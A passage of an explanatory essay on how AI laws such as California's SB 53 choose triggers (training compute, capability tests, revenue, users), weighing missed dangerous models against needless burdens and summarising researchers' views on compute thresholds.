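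Nobody has examined the missed model below the threshold, and the regulator may not know it exists. The missed model that passed evaluation is on record, so evaluators can return to it when they have better methods. Until then, customers may trust it too much because it passed.

An attacker needs only one dangerous model and will look for one that still helps, so catching three of the five removes less than three-fifths of the danger. If a missed model is available only through its developer's own service, the developer may notice the misuse and cut the attacker off, but nobody can withdraw weights that are already public. A single miss could therefore do more harm than needless duties on all 16 harmless models, though it might do none if no attacker found the model or knew how to use it.

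A regulator could instead require tests of all 100 models and have a three-in-four chance of catching the dangerous one below the threshold. At the same error rates, the tests would also wrongly flag about 12 harmless models, and developers would have to run five times as many tests.

The compute stage also partly addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them. If developers must test any model that exceeds the compute threshold, they can't avoid the law's duties by not looking.

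A developer above the compute line knows before training that it will have to run the second test, but it learns the result only when there is a model to examine. A law could cover the interval by requiring every such developer to protect its model's weights from the start of training, and relaxing that duty for models that pass. An outsider checking a classification would need to verify both the operation count and the test.

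Other second stages are possible. Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre proposes a dual trigger that combines general capability with safety benchmarks. This could cover a strong model trained with little compute, but it requires measuring every candidate's general ability first. Brundage and colleagues mention regulators with enough technical knowledge to grant quick exemptions. That would spare more harmless models, but any exemption could be a mistake.

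Whether a law joins its conditions with "and" or "or" can matter as much as the conditions themselves. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only when both compute and revenue are high. If one of the four dangerous models above the line came from a company with $400 million in revenue, that company would escape those duties whatever the model's test results. A law that required high compute, a bad test result or millions of users would catch more dangerous models but also burden more harmless ones. It would also depend on somebody taking the measurements, since a model that nobody had tested could be covered only because of its compute or number of users.

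### Choosing a trigger for a purpose

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a threshold based on what they want the rule to achieve. If the aim is to protect start-ups, a threshold based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate. If it is to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, the threshold should depend on tests of that ability, and if it is to limit disruption from wide adoption, on the model's impact. They also list three practical questions: how early anyone can know the figure, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. On verification, they cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Many apparently concluded that it did not.

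For these reasons, they conclude that training compute should not be used alone and works best, if at all, as an easy first filter. They find test results and measured impact more promising for safety policy, but doubt that enough evaluations are trustworthy yet. They also rate test results as easier to verify than compute, because an outsider can rerun a test without seeing the developer's chips. Rerunning a test can confirm a good score on a public model, but it is much less able to confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the test may fail to elicit an ability the model has.

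Legislators drew on this advice in SB 53 but chose compute and revenue, the two kinds of measure about which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues had the most reservations. Using them together avoids one of the problems, because a large company in another industry isn't covered unless it trains a model above the compute line. From 2027, when the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider roughly the same three practical questions: how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law applies, and how verifiable the answer is.

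Researchers have not agreed on a design either. The position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) finds three views in the literature: that compute thresholds are desirable if done well, that regulators should avoid them because they are poor proxies for risk, and that they are useful only in combination with measures closer to the risk. The paper cites only a handful of works for these views, and Bommasani wrote or co-wrote two of the three cited for the last one. The citations show that researchers disagree but not how many hold each position, which is one reason the paper proposes that NeurIPS survey its community and hold debates.

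The three views may be closer than they seem. Bommasani counts Heim and Koessler among the supporters of compute thresholds, but they too want compute only as a first filter. Hooker, the critic in the second group, included compute in the index she proposed as an alternative. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether it is safe for a regulator not to examine the 80 models below the line in the example above.
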